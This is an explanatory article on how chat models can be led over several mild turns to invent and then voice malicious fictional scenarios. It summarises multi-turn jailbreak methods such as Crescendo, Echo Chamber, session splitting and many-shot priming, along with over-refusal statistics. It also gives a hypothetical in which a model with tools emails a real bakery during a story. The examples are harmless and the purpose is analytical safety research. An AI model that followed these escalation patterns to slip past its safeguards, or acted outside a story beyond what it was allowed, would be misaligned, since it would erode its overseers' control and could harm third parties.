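# Multi-turn prompting that leads chat models to invent harmful fictional scenarios

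## How a chat model follows a conversation and learns to refuse

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer messages in ordinary language, and their developers train them to decline requests for harmful material. Over several mild messages, a user can still lead some of these models to invent a malicious fictional setting and then write or act from within it, even though no single message asks for anything harmful. Such a setting is a model-invented scenario, meaning that its malicious element first appears in the model's reply rather than in a user message. The pattern depends on how a chat model uses earlier messages and how it learned to refuse.

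### The conversation history

Underneath, a chat model is a language model, a large mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A piece is a word or a part of a word. The program picks one according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the slightly longer text, until the reply is complete. If $x$ is everything the model has received and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the pieces of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

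$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Each piece of a reply depends on all the pieces before it, so the first sentence narrows what the rest is likely to be. The model usually picks each piece partly by chance, so the same message can get different replies on different tries. OpenAI (2022) listed this variation among ChatGPT's limitations on the day of its release.

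In a conversation, $x$ is much more than the newest message. Call one user message together with the model's reply to it a turn, and write $q_t$ for the message and $r_t$ for the reply in turn $t$. The conversation history $H_{t-1}$ consists of all earlier messages and replies, and the model reads it again before each new reply. In the notation of Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks that run over several turns, with a "~" to mark the random draw:

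$$r_t \sim M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}.$$

Here $M$ is the model. In the first formula, the program draws the reply at random from the probabilities that the model assigns, given the new message and the history. The second formula adds the finished turn to the history. The initial history $H_0$ is either empty or holds standing instructions from the company that runs the service. So before its third reply, the model starts from the beginning and processes the first message, its first reply, the second message, its second reply and the third message, in that order.

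The model literally rereads the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes an interface that by default keeps nothing between requests. The developer's program sends the full history every time, including Claude's latest reply. (A newer feature, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side for a few minutes so the program doesn't have to resend it.) The transcript is the model's only record of the conversation, and a developer can write earlier replies in it by hand instead of using Claude's.

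Many current models produce private reasoning before the visible reply. The chat format described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model of that name, discards the reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrives but keeps the visible replies. The model's reasoning in turn two can therefore affect turn three only through the visible reply.

Much of the input to any later reply is thus the model's own writing. Willison (2022) made a casual observation about one effect of this in *A new AI game*, a blog post from ChatGPT's first week: a conversation that opened with a refusal seemed to stay harder to lead astray. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, systematically studied how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, using real conversations about coding, mathematics, creative writing and other subjects.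 They gave four models either the full history or a version with a placeholder in place of each earlier reply, and had another model compare the results. Without the earlier replies, quality fell only modestly and the answers kept to the topic about as well, partly because 36.4% of the user messages made sense entirely on their own.

In some conversations, the model's earlier replies made later ones worse. One user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model wrote correct code when its old reply was left out of the context, but when the reply was included, it carried over a setting that belonged to the first method, which caused a bug. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. The model relies too heavily on what it has already written, so errors, fabrications or habits of style pass from one reply to the next.

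In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), researchers at UC San Diego and Microsoft Research put the same idea as an inequality. Let $U_t$ be the user's messages so far and $A_{t-1}$ the model's earlier replies. Then, on average over conversations in which the model misread the task early on,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < P(\text{correct} \mid U_t).$$

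The misreading stays in the history and pulls later replies back towards it, even after the user has corrected it. On coding conversations that the researchers had picked for difficulty, the success rate rose from 15.8% to 64.4% when a separate program worked out the task from the user's messages alone and rebuilt the conversation around that task.

Models sometimes need their earlier replies. On tasks where the model operated software tools, deleting those replies reduced success to zero, because the results of earlier actions existed nowhere else. Fiction is probably closer to this case than to the coding one. The characters, places and rules of a story that a model has written exist only in its replies, so without them it couldn't follow a request to continue the story. Neither group of researchers studied harmful fiction, so their results are only indirect evidence about model-invented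 scenarios. They show that early replies can steer later ones in directions the user never asked for.

### Refusal training

A model that has only learned to predict text has no particular reason to decline anything. Refusal training is training that teaches a model to decline requests it should not fulfil, and it usually starts with worked examples. Developers collect requests, pair each with the reply they would prefer, and adjust the model until those replies become probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on unnecessary refusals, gives the quantity that this training makes as small as possible:

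$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right].$$

The probabilities are the same as before. $D$ is the collection of examples, a mixture of ordinary requests paired with helpful answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives a high probability to each successive piece of the example reply. A refusal learned this way is a likely continuation of certain kinds of text, not the result of looking up a rule. According to earlier work that the paper cites, a mixture with only about 5% refusals often yields safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts.

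The ordinary requests in the mixture matter as much as the harmful ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment that trained five models only on refusals. Three were declining more than 80% of harmless requests by the tenth training step, and the other two by the thirtieth. After the researchers mixed in helpful answers and tuned the ratio for each model, the selected versions refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts but still declined between 14.0% and 22.6% of harmless ones. This problem is usually called over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request or waters down its answer because the request resembles a harmful one.

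Training on examples has limits, so developers normally add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and is adjusted towards those that score higher. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first had trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, which predicts which reply a person would prefer, and adjusted the chat model over several rounds so that its replies scored higher. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, describes two later methods that reduce the human labour or simplify the training. Constitutional AI replaces human labels of harmful output with a written list of principles, which the model uses to criticise and revise its own replies. Direct preference optimization learns from pairs of better and worse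 replies without a separate reward model.

What the score rewards makes a real difference. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI's models traditionally learned a yes-or-no decision about the request: comply if the user's intent looks harmless, refuse if it looks harmful. They show the weakness with two requests for identical technical information. OpenAI's model o3 answered the one in neutral wording and refused the one whose wording hinted at a bad purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a score for the reply itself,

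$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a serious violation of the safety rules to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. (This $r$ is a reward and has nothing to do with the reply $r_t$.) A very helpful answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$ earns 0.45. A more general answer that breaks no rule, with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, earns 0.6, so training favours it. In a controlled comparison, models that trained on this score were safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

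The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example of the whole procedure at Reflection, a company that publishes its models for anyone to download. A model that was given Reflection's safety policy first wrote several candidate answers, each with its reasoning. A second model removed answers that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The final training examples also left out the policy, so the model being trained had to learn to answer without it. Over repeated rounds, Reflection looked for prompts that defeated the current version and added them to the data. It then trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

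Some of Reflection's examples are whole conversations, but the model trains only on the last reply in each. The earlier replies may contain forbidden material, and the model practises recovering from it. Reflection reports that the finished model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Both figures are averages over conversation turns and kinds of harm, so they don't measure how Beam handles a malicious scenario it invented itself.

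### Filters outside the model

Most services supplement the chat model with other safeguards. One is a safety filter, a separate system that inspects messages or replies and flags or blocks the ones it classes as unsafe. ChatGPT had one from the start, and OpenAI expected it to miss some unsafe content and raise some false alarms. If the chat model complies with a request it should have declined, the filter can still stop the reply from reaching the user.

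The usefulness of the second decision depends on how much the filter inspects. *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes filters that inspect a single turn, a full conversation, or several linked conversations. A single-turn filter has little to catch when each message is mild on its own.

Showing the filter more text may cause another problem if the filter is itself a language model. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested a separate program that was supposed to work out the user's task, and it did badly whenever it could read the chat model's earlier replies. On two of three tasks, the result was worse than with no intervention, and instructing the program to rely only on what the user had asked for did not close the gap. Reconstructing a task is quite different from judging safety, but the result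 is a reason not to assume that a separate model is unaffected by the conversation history it reads.

### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its training or rules forbid. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* explained that the word comes from phones, because people jailbreak iPhones to run apps that Apple has not approved.

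OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by 4 December Willison was describing how users got past refusals by presenting a request as material for a novel. In that case the user, not the model, supplies the malicious premise. Research first focused on single prompts and turned to whole conversations around 2024, with work such as Crescendo, a gradual escalation method, and MHJ, a collection of 537 jailbreak conversations by human testers. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reviews both. By October 2026, *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, was describing the shift to multi-turn forms as decisive.

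To measure any of this, researchers need someone to decide what counts as a success. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. Li and colleagues write the decision as a score $s_t = J(O_t, T)$, where $T$ is the forbidden goal that the tester has set, $O_t$ is the output after turn $t$ (in the simplest case just the latest reply) and $J$ is the judge. The attempt succeeds if the score reaches a fixed threshold $\tau$ at some turn within the limit $N$:

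$$\exists\, t \le N \ \text{ such that } \ s_t \ge \tau.$$

The same model could serve as a judge or a safety filter, but a filter protects a running service while a judge measures results in a test. Zhang and colleagues allow for judges that read only a reply and judges that read the entire conversation. The choice could well matter for a story, since a passage that looks harmless alone may read differently after the pages before it.

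The attack success rate is the share of test goals for which a judge finds that the model produced the forbidden content:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{goals with at least one success}}{\text{all goals tested}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use 159 goals from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. If a method succeeded on 53 of them, its success rate would be 33%. Successes are counted per goal, not per message, so a goal counts once whether the model complied on the first attempt or the twentieth. The rate depends on the judge and on how many attempts the tester allows.

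## What makes a scenario the model's own invention

A judge's score leaves out who brought the malicious idea into the conversation, and on that point a model-invented scenario differs from most other jailbreaks. A conversation follows the pattern if it meets four conditions:

1. No user message states a harmful goal.
2. The malicious element first appears in one of the model's replies.
3. Later replies build on that element.
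4. The model comes to write or act from inside the setting, as someone who belongs to it would.

### Two rival bakers

Suppose a user asks for a short story about two bakers, Odile and Bram, who have shops on the same street and both want to win the cake prize at the summer fair. The model describes the street and the rivalry, then has Odile let herself into Bram's kitchen through an open window the night before the fair and swap his sugar for salt. The user asks what happens next. The model writes that Bram's cake disgusts the judges, Odile wins, and she pays Bram's apprentice to keep quiet about the window. Then the user asks for a page of Odile's diary from that week. In the model's entry, Odile is pleased with herself and already planning something for the autumn fair.

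| Element of the story | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Two bakers on one street, the fair, the prize | User |
| The salt in the sugar jar | Model |
| The bribed apprentice | Model, building on the salt |
| The idea of a diary page | User |
| Odile's plan for the autumn fair | Model, writing as Odile |

The user never states a harmful goal in any message. The user wanted a story, then more of it, then a diary page. A goal here is something the user wants to bring about or find out, so a gloomy theme alone doesn't count. If the user had asked how to spoil a real competitor's stock without getting caught, this condition would fail, even if the question were part of a story about fictional bakers.

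The malicious element also appears first in a reply. Call the element $E$, here the swapped sugar, and let $k$ be the first turn whose reply contains it. With $q_t$ for the user's messages and $r_t$ for the replies, as before, the condition is

$$E \in r_k \quad \text{and} \quad E \notin q_1, \dots, q_k.$$

A reader can quickly check this by covering the replies and reading only the user's messages up to that point. A reader could guess that two bakers who want the same prize will probably quarrel, but nobody could predict the detail about the salt.

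Whether later replies build on the element is a question about what would have happened without it. Let $H^{-E}$ be the conversation history with the swap edited out and everything else left alone. Then for some later turn $j > k$,

$$P(r_j \mid q_j, H_{j-1}) \gg P(r_j \mid q_j, H^{-E}_{j-1}).$$

In words, the later reply is much more likely with the swap in the history than without it. The bribe easily meets this condition, since Odile has nothing to hide after an honest contest. Huang and colleagues made a blunter edit of this kind, replacing whole replies with placeholders.

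This condition is separate because harmful text in the conversation history can have little effect on a model's replies. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. When they presented the advice as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned. The share was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when they presented the same advice as examples of how the assistant answers.

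They also placed the advice in the conversation history as the model's own earlier replies. This alone had almost no effect, and the misaligned share stayed between 0% and 4.8% in all their tests of this kind on Gemini and Grok 4.1. When they added an instruction to continue in the same style and attitude, the share rose by about 45 percentage points on Gemini. In a separate test, a similar instruction had no such effect when the text to continue was harmless. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no difference between examples and documents.

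These experiments involved no fiction, and the researchers supplied the harmful replies themselves, so the results are relevant to model-invented scenarios but don't test them directly. A request for the next chapter resembles the instruction to continue, but it is much narrower because it concerns the plot and not how the model should treat unrelated questions.

The diary page meets the last condition. In the first two replies, the model described Odile from outside as a narrator, who can disapprove of her. In the diary, it writes as Odile and includes her plans. The model would need tools to act from inside the setting, for example by emailing a real apprentice a real offer of money in Odile's name.

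The bakers example meets all four conditions but does no harm because everyone knows that salt ruins a cake. The conditions establish where a malicious idea came from, not whether a story built on it can do harm outside the story.

### Why the source of an idea matters

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It separates instructed outputs, which a user or business explicitly requested, from uninstructed ones, which rest on Claude's own judgment. Anthropic generally holds uninstructed outputs to a higher standard. The document compares a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative with one who does so because the client told him to. It considers the first more culpable, though both behaved badly.

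By that standard, the model is more responsible for sabotage it thought up than for sabotage the user ordered. The diary page is harder to classify because the user requested it but the model chose what Odile would plan on it. Most of what a model writes in a long story combines the user's requests with the model's choices in this way, so the distinction becomes less useful as the story goes on.

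An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, made a related distinction. According to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model was not supposed to produce restricted content, such as hazardous information, but it could transform such content, for instance by translating it, when the user had provided it. That exception might cover translating a user's dangerous passage, but it would not cover a passage the model invented.

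### Patterns that look similar

The most similar case is one where the user or a developer assigns the model a villain's role, as in the novel-writing trick that Willison described. This doesn't count as the model's own invention because the malicious element doesn't come first from the model. Assigned villains can be legitimate. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a paper on whether models keep to the roles they are given, includes a specification, written in advance, for an antagonist in a game. The character should stay menacing and turn down alliances with the player. Its threats must remain within the fictional world, its menace should come from implication and not from graphic detail, and it must ease off at once when the player gives a safety signal. Odile has no such specification because the model made her up as it wrote, so whatever limits she has come from the model's general training.

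Outside fiction, too, the dangerous part of an exchange often comes from the user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports on conversations between the companion app Replika and AI-simulated users. Of Replika's harmful replies, 65.8% followed a message in which the user voiced an intention to do something risky. When Replika supported or mirrored such a message, 71.8% of its replies were harmful. Neutral messages had some of the lowest rates of harm. Replika mostly echoed a danger the user had already raised, so these conversations don't meet the condition that the malicious element come first from the model. They were not stories, and the 65.8% partly reflects how often the simulated users said risky things. But they suggest that, at least in this app, harmful replies come from the model's own invention less often than from what the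 user has said.

In other attacks, the user pursues a harmful goal by gradual escalation. The early messages may be as mild as the ones about the bakers, but one message eventually asks for the forbidden content. These attacks therefore don't meet the condition that no user message states a harmful goal.

A user can also split a task across separate sessions, get one harmless-looking part from each, and combine the parts afterwards. Each session has its own history, so no reply builds on a reply from another session. The malicious element usually appears only in the combined result, which the model never receives.

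Some users fill a prompt with a long list of invented exchanges in which an assistant gives harmful answers, hoping that the model will continue the series. All the malicious material is in the user's message, however it is labelled. Liu and colleagues' experiments were similar, but they used only eight examples and measured whether bad behaviour spread to unrelated questions. On Gemini, the effect for financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, where the model refused more often.

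Finally, models write dark fiction even without an adversary. When a user asks for a murder mystery, the model has to invent a murderer, but the user ordered the crime, so the malicious element is hardly the model's own. When a user asks for a story about something innocent, the model may still default to including a villain. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down* (2026), a study of writing with language models, found that the models tended to fall back on set formulas in folktales, and suggests that genre conventions in the training data may steer what they write. *StorySpark* (2026), which presents a program for generating story premises, cautions that its output may inherit unsafe associations or sensational patterns from the underlying model, and that its search procedure may amplify them if the automatic judges score them highly. This is a warning, not a measured result.

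A single dark story usually fails the condition that later replies build on the malicious element, because there are no later replies. A long innocent collaboration may meet all four conditions. The story about the bakers does, though the user only wanted a nice story. A reader can't tell from the transcript whether a user was innocent or hoped for this turn of events, because both kinds of user could have typed the same words. They differ in what they wanted and what they do with the result. The four conditions therefore describe a kind of conversation, whatever the user intended. Whether such a conversation is also a jailbreak depends on what the model produced in it.

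### Hints and other borderline cases

Users seldom spell everything out, and developers increasingly want models to infer what they mean. A model that is good at this will also be good at completing a hint. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) says that models need to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand human intentions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform that understanding. Anthropic asks for something similar, but says Claude shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants.

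The model invents less of a scenario when the user's hints are more specific. Suppose the user had asked for a story in which something happens to Bram's sugar on the night before the fair. The message doesn't mention sabotage, and the model is still the one to mention salt. But a reader who saw only the user's messages could roughly guess the malicious element, so the model no longer introduces it. If the user had asked for a rivalry that "turns nasty", the reader would expect something nasty without knowing what, so that case could be classified either way.

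Sampling can show that the model's invention was predictable, but not that the user supplied it. Suppose someone sends the same message a hundred times in fresh conversations, and sabotage appears in 95 replies. The message may have implied sabotage, but an ordinary message about rival bakers might also score high, because such stories often involve it. A user who relies on the model being predictable is still relying on it to invent the sabotage. Covering the replies is a cruder test, but it separates what the user supplied from what the model predictably added.

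A user can also hint at a purpose outside the story. If the user remarks between chapters that a bakery down the road deserves the same treatment, the salt may still be the model's idea, but the scenario fails the condition about harmful goals, because "states" has to include hints that any reader would understand.

Sometimes the model is the one that hints at harm. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) scores replies from −3 to 3, and two of its grades describe such cases. Both apply to replies that contain no harmful vocabulary. A reply gets −1 if it risks prompting the user to raise a harmful topic, and −2 if it conveys harmful content when read with the whole conversation. Suppose the model ends a chapter with Odile looking thoughtfully at Bram's open window, and the user asks whether she climbs in and spoils the sugar. That chapter resembles a mild version of the −1 case. The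 user named the sabotage first, so the scenario doesn't meet the condition that the sabotage come from the model, even though the model hinted at it.

In a variant of the −2 case, no single turn clearly introduces the sabotage. Odile asks about Bram's recipe in one reply, buys far too much salt in the next and comes home late in a third, but no sentence describes the swap. If anyone invented the sabotage, the model did, but the definition sets turn $k$ at the point where an attentive reader would catch on, and attentive readers will disagree about where that is.

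Choosing one of the model's suggestions is different from hinting at an idea. If the model offers three ways to continue and the user picks the one with the salt, the user has steered the conversation, but the model introduced the salt and the user stated no harmful goal. All four conditions can still hold. This seems right, because conditions that ruled out all steering would exclude nearly every conversation.

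If a user copies the diary page into a new chat and asks for more, the user has introduced the malicious element in that conversation, even if the same model wrote every word of the page. The model also hasn't introduced the element if a developer wrote it into the "earlier replies" by hand. That transcript looks exactly like a model-invented scenario because the replies are labeled as the model's, but the label doesn't prove who wrote them.

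Other stories don't meet every condition. The model might mention the salt once and then, when the user asks for more, write about the weather at the fair, so nothing builds on the sabotage. Or it might develop the plot over many turns but never write from inside the setting, because it stays a narrator throughout or steps out to discuss Odile's motives like a literary critic.

### The SoK taxonomy

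The most systematic map of multi-turn attacks is the one in *SoK*, for which Li and colleagues last updated their literature search in August 2026. They sorted the 45 methods in their review by what the attacker arranges in order to advance a harmful intent:

- In dialogue escalation, the attacker arranges the content of the messages, so that earlier turns change how the model interprets later ones.
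- In strategy refinement, the attacker works on the plan behind the messages, and either fixes it in advance or revises it in response to the replies.
- In trajectory branching, the attacker explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to steer the others.
- In session splitting, the attacker divides the goal among isolated conversations and combines the results outside them.

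These categories overlap, so MHJ, the collection of jailbreaks by human testers, appears under escalation, refinement and branching. Sorting the methods took some judgment, and two reviewers initially agreed on 40 of the 45.

Model-invented scenarios fit best under dialogue escalation. The salt in the first reply changes the meaning of "what happens next?", and the request for a diary page involves a villain from earlier in the conversation, though the request doesn't mention one. Work on two methods in this category had already included the idea that a model's own output can lead a conversation into harmful content. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), which introduced Crescendo, pointed to a model's tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, especially its own. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) described a self-reinforcing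 loop in which a model repeats and amplifies its earlier content. Li and colleagues classify both methods as psychological forms of escalation, and their experiments suggest that organising a conversation this way has an effect beyond that of its length.

The fit is not perfect, because the taxonomy starts from an attacker who has a goal. In Li and colleagues' model of an attack, the attacker draws each message from a distribution that depends on that goal. Simplified to a single conversation, this is

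$$q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, H_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $T$ is again the forbidden goal, $\sigma_t$ is the current strategy and $\pi$ is the attacker's way of turning them into messages. The judge then scores the output against the same $T$. For a user who has a particular forbidden text in mind and waits for the model to supply the setting, this works well enough. Someone who is merely curious how dark the story will get has no $T$, or only a very vague one. The user with the bakers has none at all. Their conversation has no place in the taxonomy, and a judge that compares replies with a target would have nothing to compare the diary page with.

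## When harm inside a story is harm outside it

Odile's diary page has no forbidden goal behind it, and it almost certainly couldn't hurt anyone outside the story. Other dark passages could, but whether they do depends little on how wicked the characters are.

### Depicting, supplying and acting

A model in a dark scenario may do three separate things. It may depict harm, as when it writes that Odile ruined Bram's cake and enjoyed it. It may supply operational content, information that would help someone do harm even without the story. If it has tools, it may take real actions, such as sending an email or running a program.

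Harm depicted in a story happens only to its characters. Operational content, such as working instructions, usually harms nobody until a reader uses it. If the model takes a real action while telling the story, that action takes effect whether or not anyone reads the story.

A single reply can contain a depiction of harm, text that someone could reuse, and an action that reaches a stranger outside the story. Suppose the user has connected the model to an email account. The model writes the scene in which Odile bribes the apprentice, includes the full letter offering him money, and emails the letter to a real bakery.

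### Removing the story

To tell depiction from operational content, a reader can cross out the names, plot, feelings and narrator's voice, then write down what is left as plain statements or as text that someone could copy. If what is left would help a person do harm that they couldn't easily have done before, the passage contains operational content.

| Passage | What is left without the story |
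|---|---|
| Odile swaps Bram's sugar for salt | Salt looks like sugar and ruins a cake |
| Odile lies awake and pictures Bram's shop in flames | Nothing |
| Bram opens a locked flour store with a trick his uncle taught him | Some people can open locks without a key |
| Odile forges a note saying that the fair has moved to Sunday, and the story prints it in full | A note that anyone could send with the names changed |
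| Odile bakes her prize cake, with every weight and oven temperature | A working cake recipe |

Tone is a poor guide to this kind of harm. The burning shop is the darkest image in the table but gives the reader nothing usable outside the story, while the cheerful baking scene gives the most. In the lock passage, the reader learns that Bram knows a trick but not what it is. The forged note contains hardly any information, but it is a finished text that someone could use as is.

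How useful information is depends on what people already have, so common knowledge, such as facts about salt, adds little. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a similar reason for its exception for translating a user's own material. The extra risk is small because the user already has the material. The exception doesn't allow the model to work out missing parts, so it couldn't fill a gap in a dangerous procedure, even if the user presented the gap as a hole in the plot.

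In a long conversation, the test has to cover the whole story. Write $I$ for whatever is left after the story is gone, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the model's replies. Then

$$I(r_1, \dots, r_n) \supseteq I(r_1) \cup \dots \cup I(r_n).$$

A story's chapters together give the reader at least as much usable information as they do separately, and sometimes more. If a character lists her ingredients in the first chapter, weighs them in the third and sets the oven in the sixth, the reader can piece together the full recipe even though no single chapter contains it.

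Applying the test also requires some knowledge of the subject. Someone who has never baked can't tell whether Odile's recipe works, and automated judges have similar trouble with replies inside stories.

OpenAI considers the user's indicated purpose as well as the information requested. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should refuse to give the volume of a spherical bomb to a user who says they want to build one, although the formula is in any school textbook. It should answer if the user shows no sign of wanting to build the bomb. OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has indicated a criminal purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose. In a model-invented scenario, the user has indicated no such purpose, and the purposes of a character such as Odile aren't the user's. A model applying the rule can therefore judge by little except the content of its own reply.

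### The argument that it is only fiction

A user who wants a model to write anything at all inside a story can argue as follows:

1. A story asserts nothing about the world.
2. Only assertions and instructions enable harm.
3. So a story enables no harm.

The first premise is right about what an author does. Someone who writes that Odile climbed through a window isn't lying, though no Odile exists. But a sentence can be true without anyone asserting it, and readers often learn true things from novels. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, discussing historical fiction, would want a model to point out that nobody can reload a musket lying down, but might not want to hear that the Duke of Wellington was really at the other end of the battlefield. A novel that gets the musket right and moves the Duke asserts neither detail, but its readers still learn something about muskets.

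The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that stories contain no instructions, but many do. When Odile's grandmother in a story tells her to fold in the egg whites last, a reader can follow the instruction too.

The second premise is the one that fails. Whether a text enables something depends on what a reader can get out of it, not on what the author was doing when writing it. If the weights are right, Odile's recipe works in a real oven whether the author meant it as an assertion, an instruction or local colour.

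The unreliability of fiction is only a partial defense. Novelists make up technical details, and a reader usually can't tell which ones, so a story is less reliable than a manual. But a reader can check a doubtful detail elsewhere, and a wrong detail can injure the person who tries it. The defense is also weaker for a chat model than for a novelist who has never studied the subject, because the same model would also answer a factual question.

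The argument does support the narrower conclusion that a model that writes a cruel speech for Odile has not said anything cruel to anyone or endorsed her view of Bram. This is usually enough to defend scenes that only depict harm.

### What writers need

Crime, war and horror fiction need believable villains. A murder mystery fails if the murderer is obviously harmless, and a war novel in which nobody does anything unforgivable gives a false picture of war. Horror readers want to be frightened. A model that softens every villain, or makes each one quickly repent, is not much use for writing in these genres.

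Villains are usually made credible by their motives, their excuses and how other people behave around them, rather than by detailed descriptions of their methods. A thriller can establish that a character is a brilliant safe-breaker by having her notice, in passing, that a rival has damaged a lock. The reader has to believe that she can open the safe but doesn't have to learn how. Most dark scenes therefore probably contain nothing a reader could use to cause harm, though this is a judgment about how fiction works and isn't based on measurement.

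Writers also have good reason to want a model that invents the malice itself, because an author who must specify every cruel act in advance has to do most of the work and loses any chance of being surprised. A rule against inventing malice would therefore make models refuse many honest users while blocking little content that could help someone cause real harm.

OpenAI accepts much of this. When it announced an earlier version of the Spec in February 2025, it endorsed the idea that AI should help people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions".

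Some writers need procedural detail. Readers enjoy a heist novel partly for its engineering, and those who know about muskets will notice a mistake about them. If a model omits or blurs the crucial step, the book may be slightly worse. That seems acceptable when the procedure could get people killed, since hardly any reader could tell that the step was missing. There is no reason to omit steps when the procedure involves muskets or cakes.

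### Harm without instructions

The story-removal test checks for content that someone could use outside the story, so it can miss content that is harmful in other ways, such as hateful material. The 2025 Spec forbids content that demeans people for their race, religion, disability or similar characteristics. It allows depictions of such content in critical, analytical or educational contexts if they don't endorse it, but doesn't mention fiction there. OpenAI illustrates a related rule with a line of extremist propaganda. The model may quote the line if it labels it as propaganda and explains why it is harmful, but may not repeat it without critical framing.

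A novel can provide that framing through the scene itself. If a bigot rants at a family dinner and his daughter answers him, the scene shows what he is and what he does to the people around him. An uninterrupted ten-minute speech at a fictional rally is different, because anyone could lift it out of the story and give it at a real one. Another of OpenAI's examples is a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group that opens with a disclaimer that the model doesn't share these views. The disclaimer doesn't make the pamphlet acceptable, and neither would a thin fictional frame.

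OpenAI forbids depiction itself in one category, sexual content involving minors. Its models must never produce such content, whether fictional or real, even if the request has a literary purpose or the user supplies their own draft.

A story may also hurt the person reading it. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should respond with support and point to help when the context strongly suggests that a user's life or safety is at risk, even if the user has not mentioned suicide or self-harm. Fiction makes this hard to judge. A user whose main character has lost the same job and marriage as they have may be working on a novel or describing their own distress. The reader's age matters too, because a long feud or romance with an invented character may mean something different to a fourteen-year-old than to a professional writer, even if their messages are identical. According to OpenAI's *Model Release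 Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified the principles on appropriate relational interactions for teenagers.

These rules are evidence of what OpenAI worries about, not of how often dark fiction harms anyone. The Replika study doesn't help much either, because it counted harmful replies to simulated users, who couldn't be hurt.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on fiction

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that it drops most of the detailed rules on style and now calls the model "GPT". Cornelißen also quotes OpenAI's caution that its live models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, which rule out helping with harms such as terrorism and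 weapons of mass destruction, are unchanged, and the order in which instructions override each other is essentially the same.

Several rules in the October 2025 version bear directly on stories:

- Detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities are off limits regardless of context. OpenAI's example is a precise drug recipe, for which even a historical question makes no exception.
- Extreme gore and erotica are normally off limits, but artistic contexts can justify them.
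- Forbidden content in disguise counts as the content itself. OpenAI mentions text written backwards, in cipher or in another language. A recipe broken up into dialogue is arguably no better hidden.

On this approach, a story can excuse a bloody scene but not a working method. That is close to what the story-removal test recommends.

Under another rule from 2025, the model's own earlier replies have no authority and should not influence how it interprets higher-level principles. Suppose that in its second reply a model invents a city where a guild of poisoners is legal. In its sixth reply, the model can use the guild's laws to decide what a character would do, but those laws don't change what the model is allowed to write. This is probably the most relevant rule in the Spec for model-invented scenarios, but it is hard to follow because the model rereads the guild's laws before every new reply.

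Anthropic relies less on rules of this sort. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the October update widened the gap. But the constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for content the user didn't ask for. If a user asks for a poisoning scene and Claude adds a working method unasked, the method is fairly clearly harder to justify than the poisoning.

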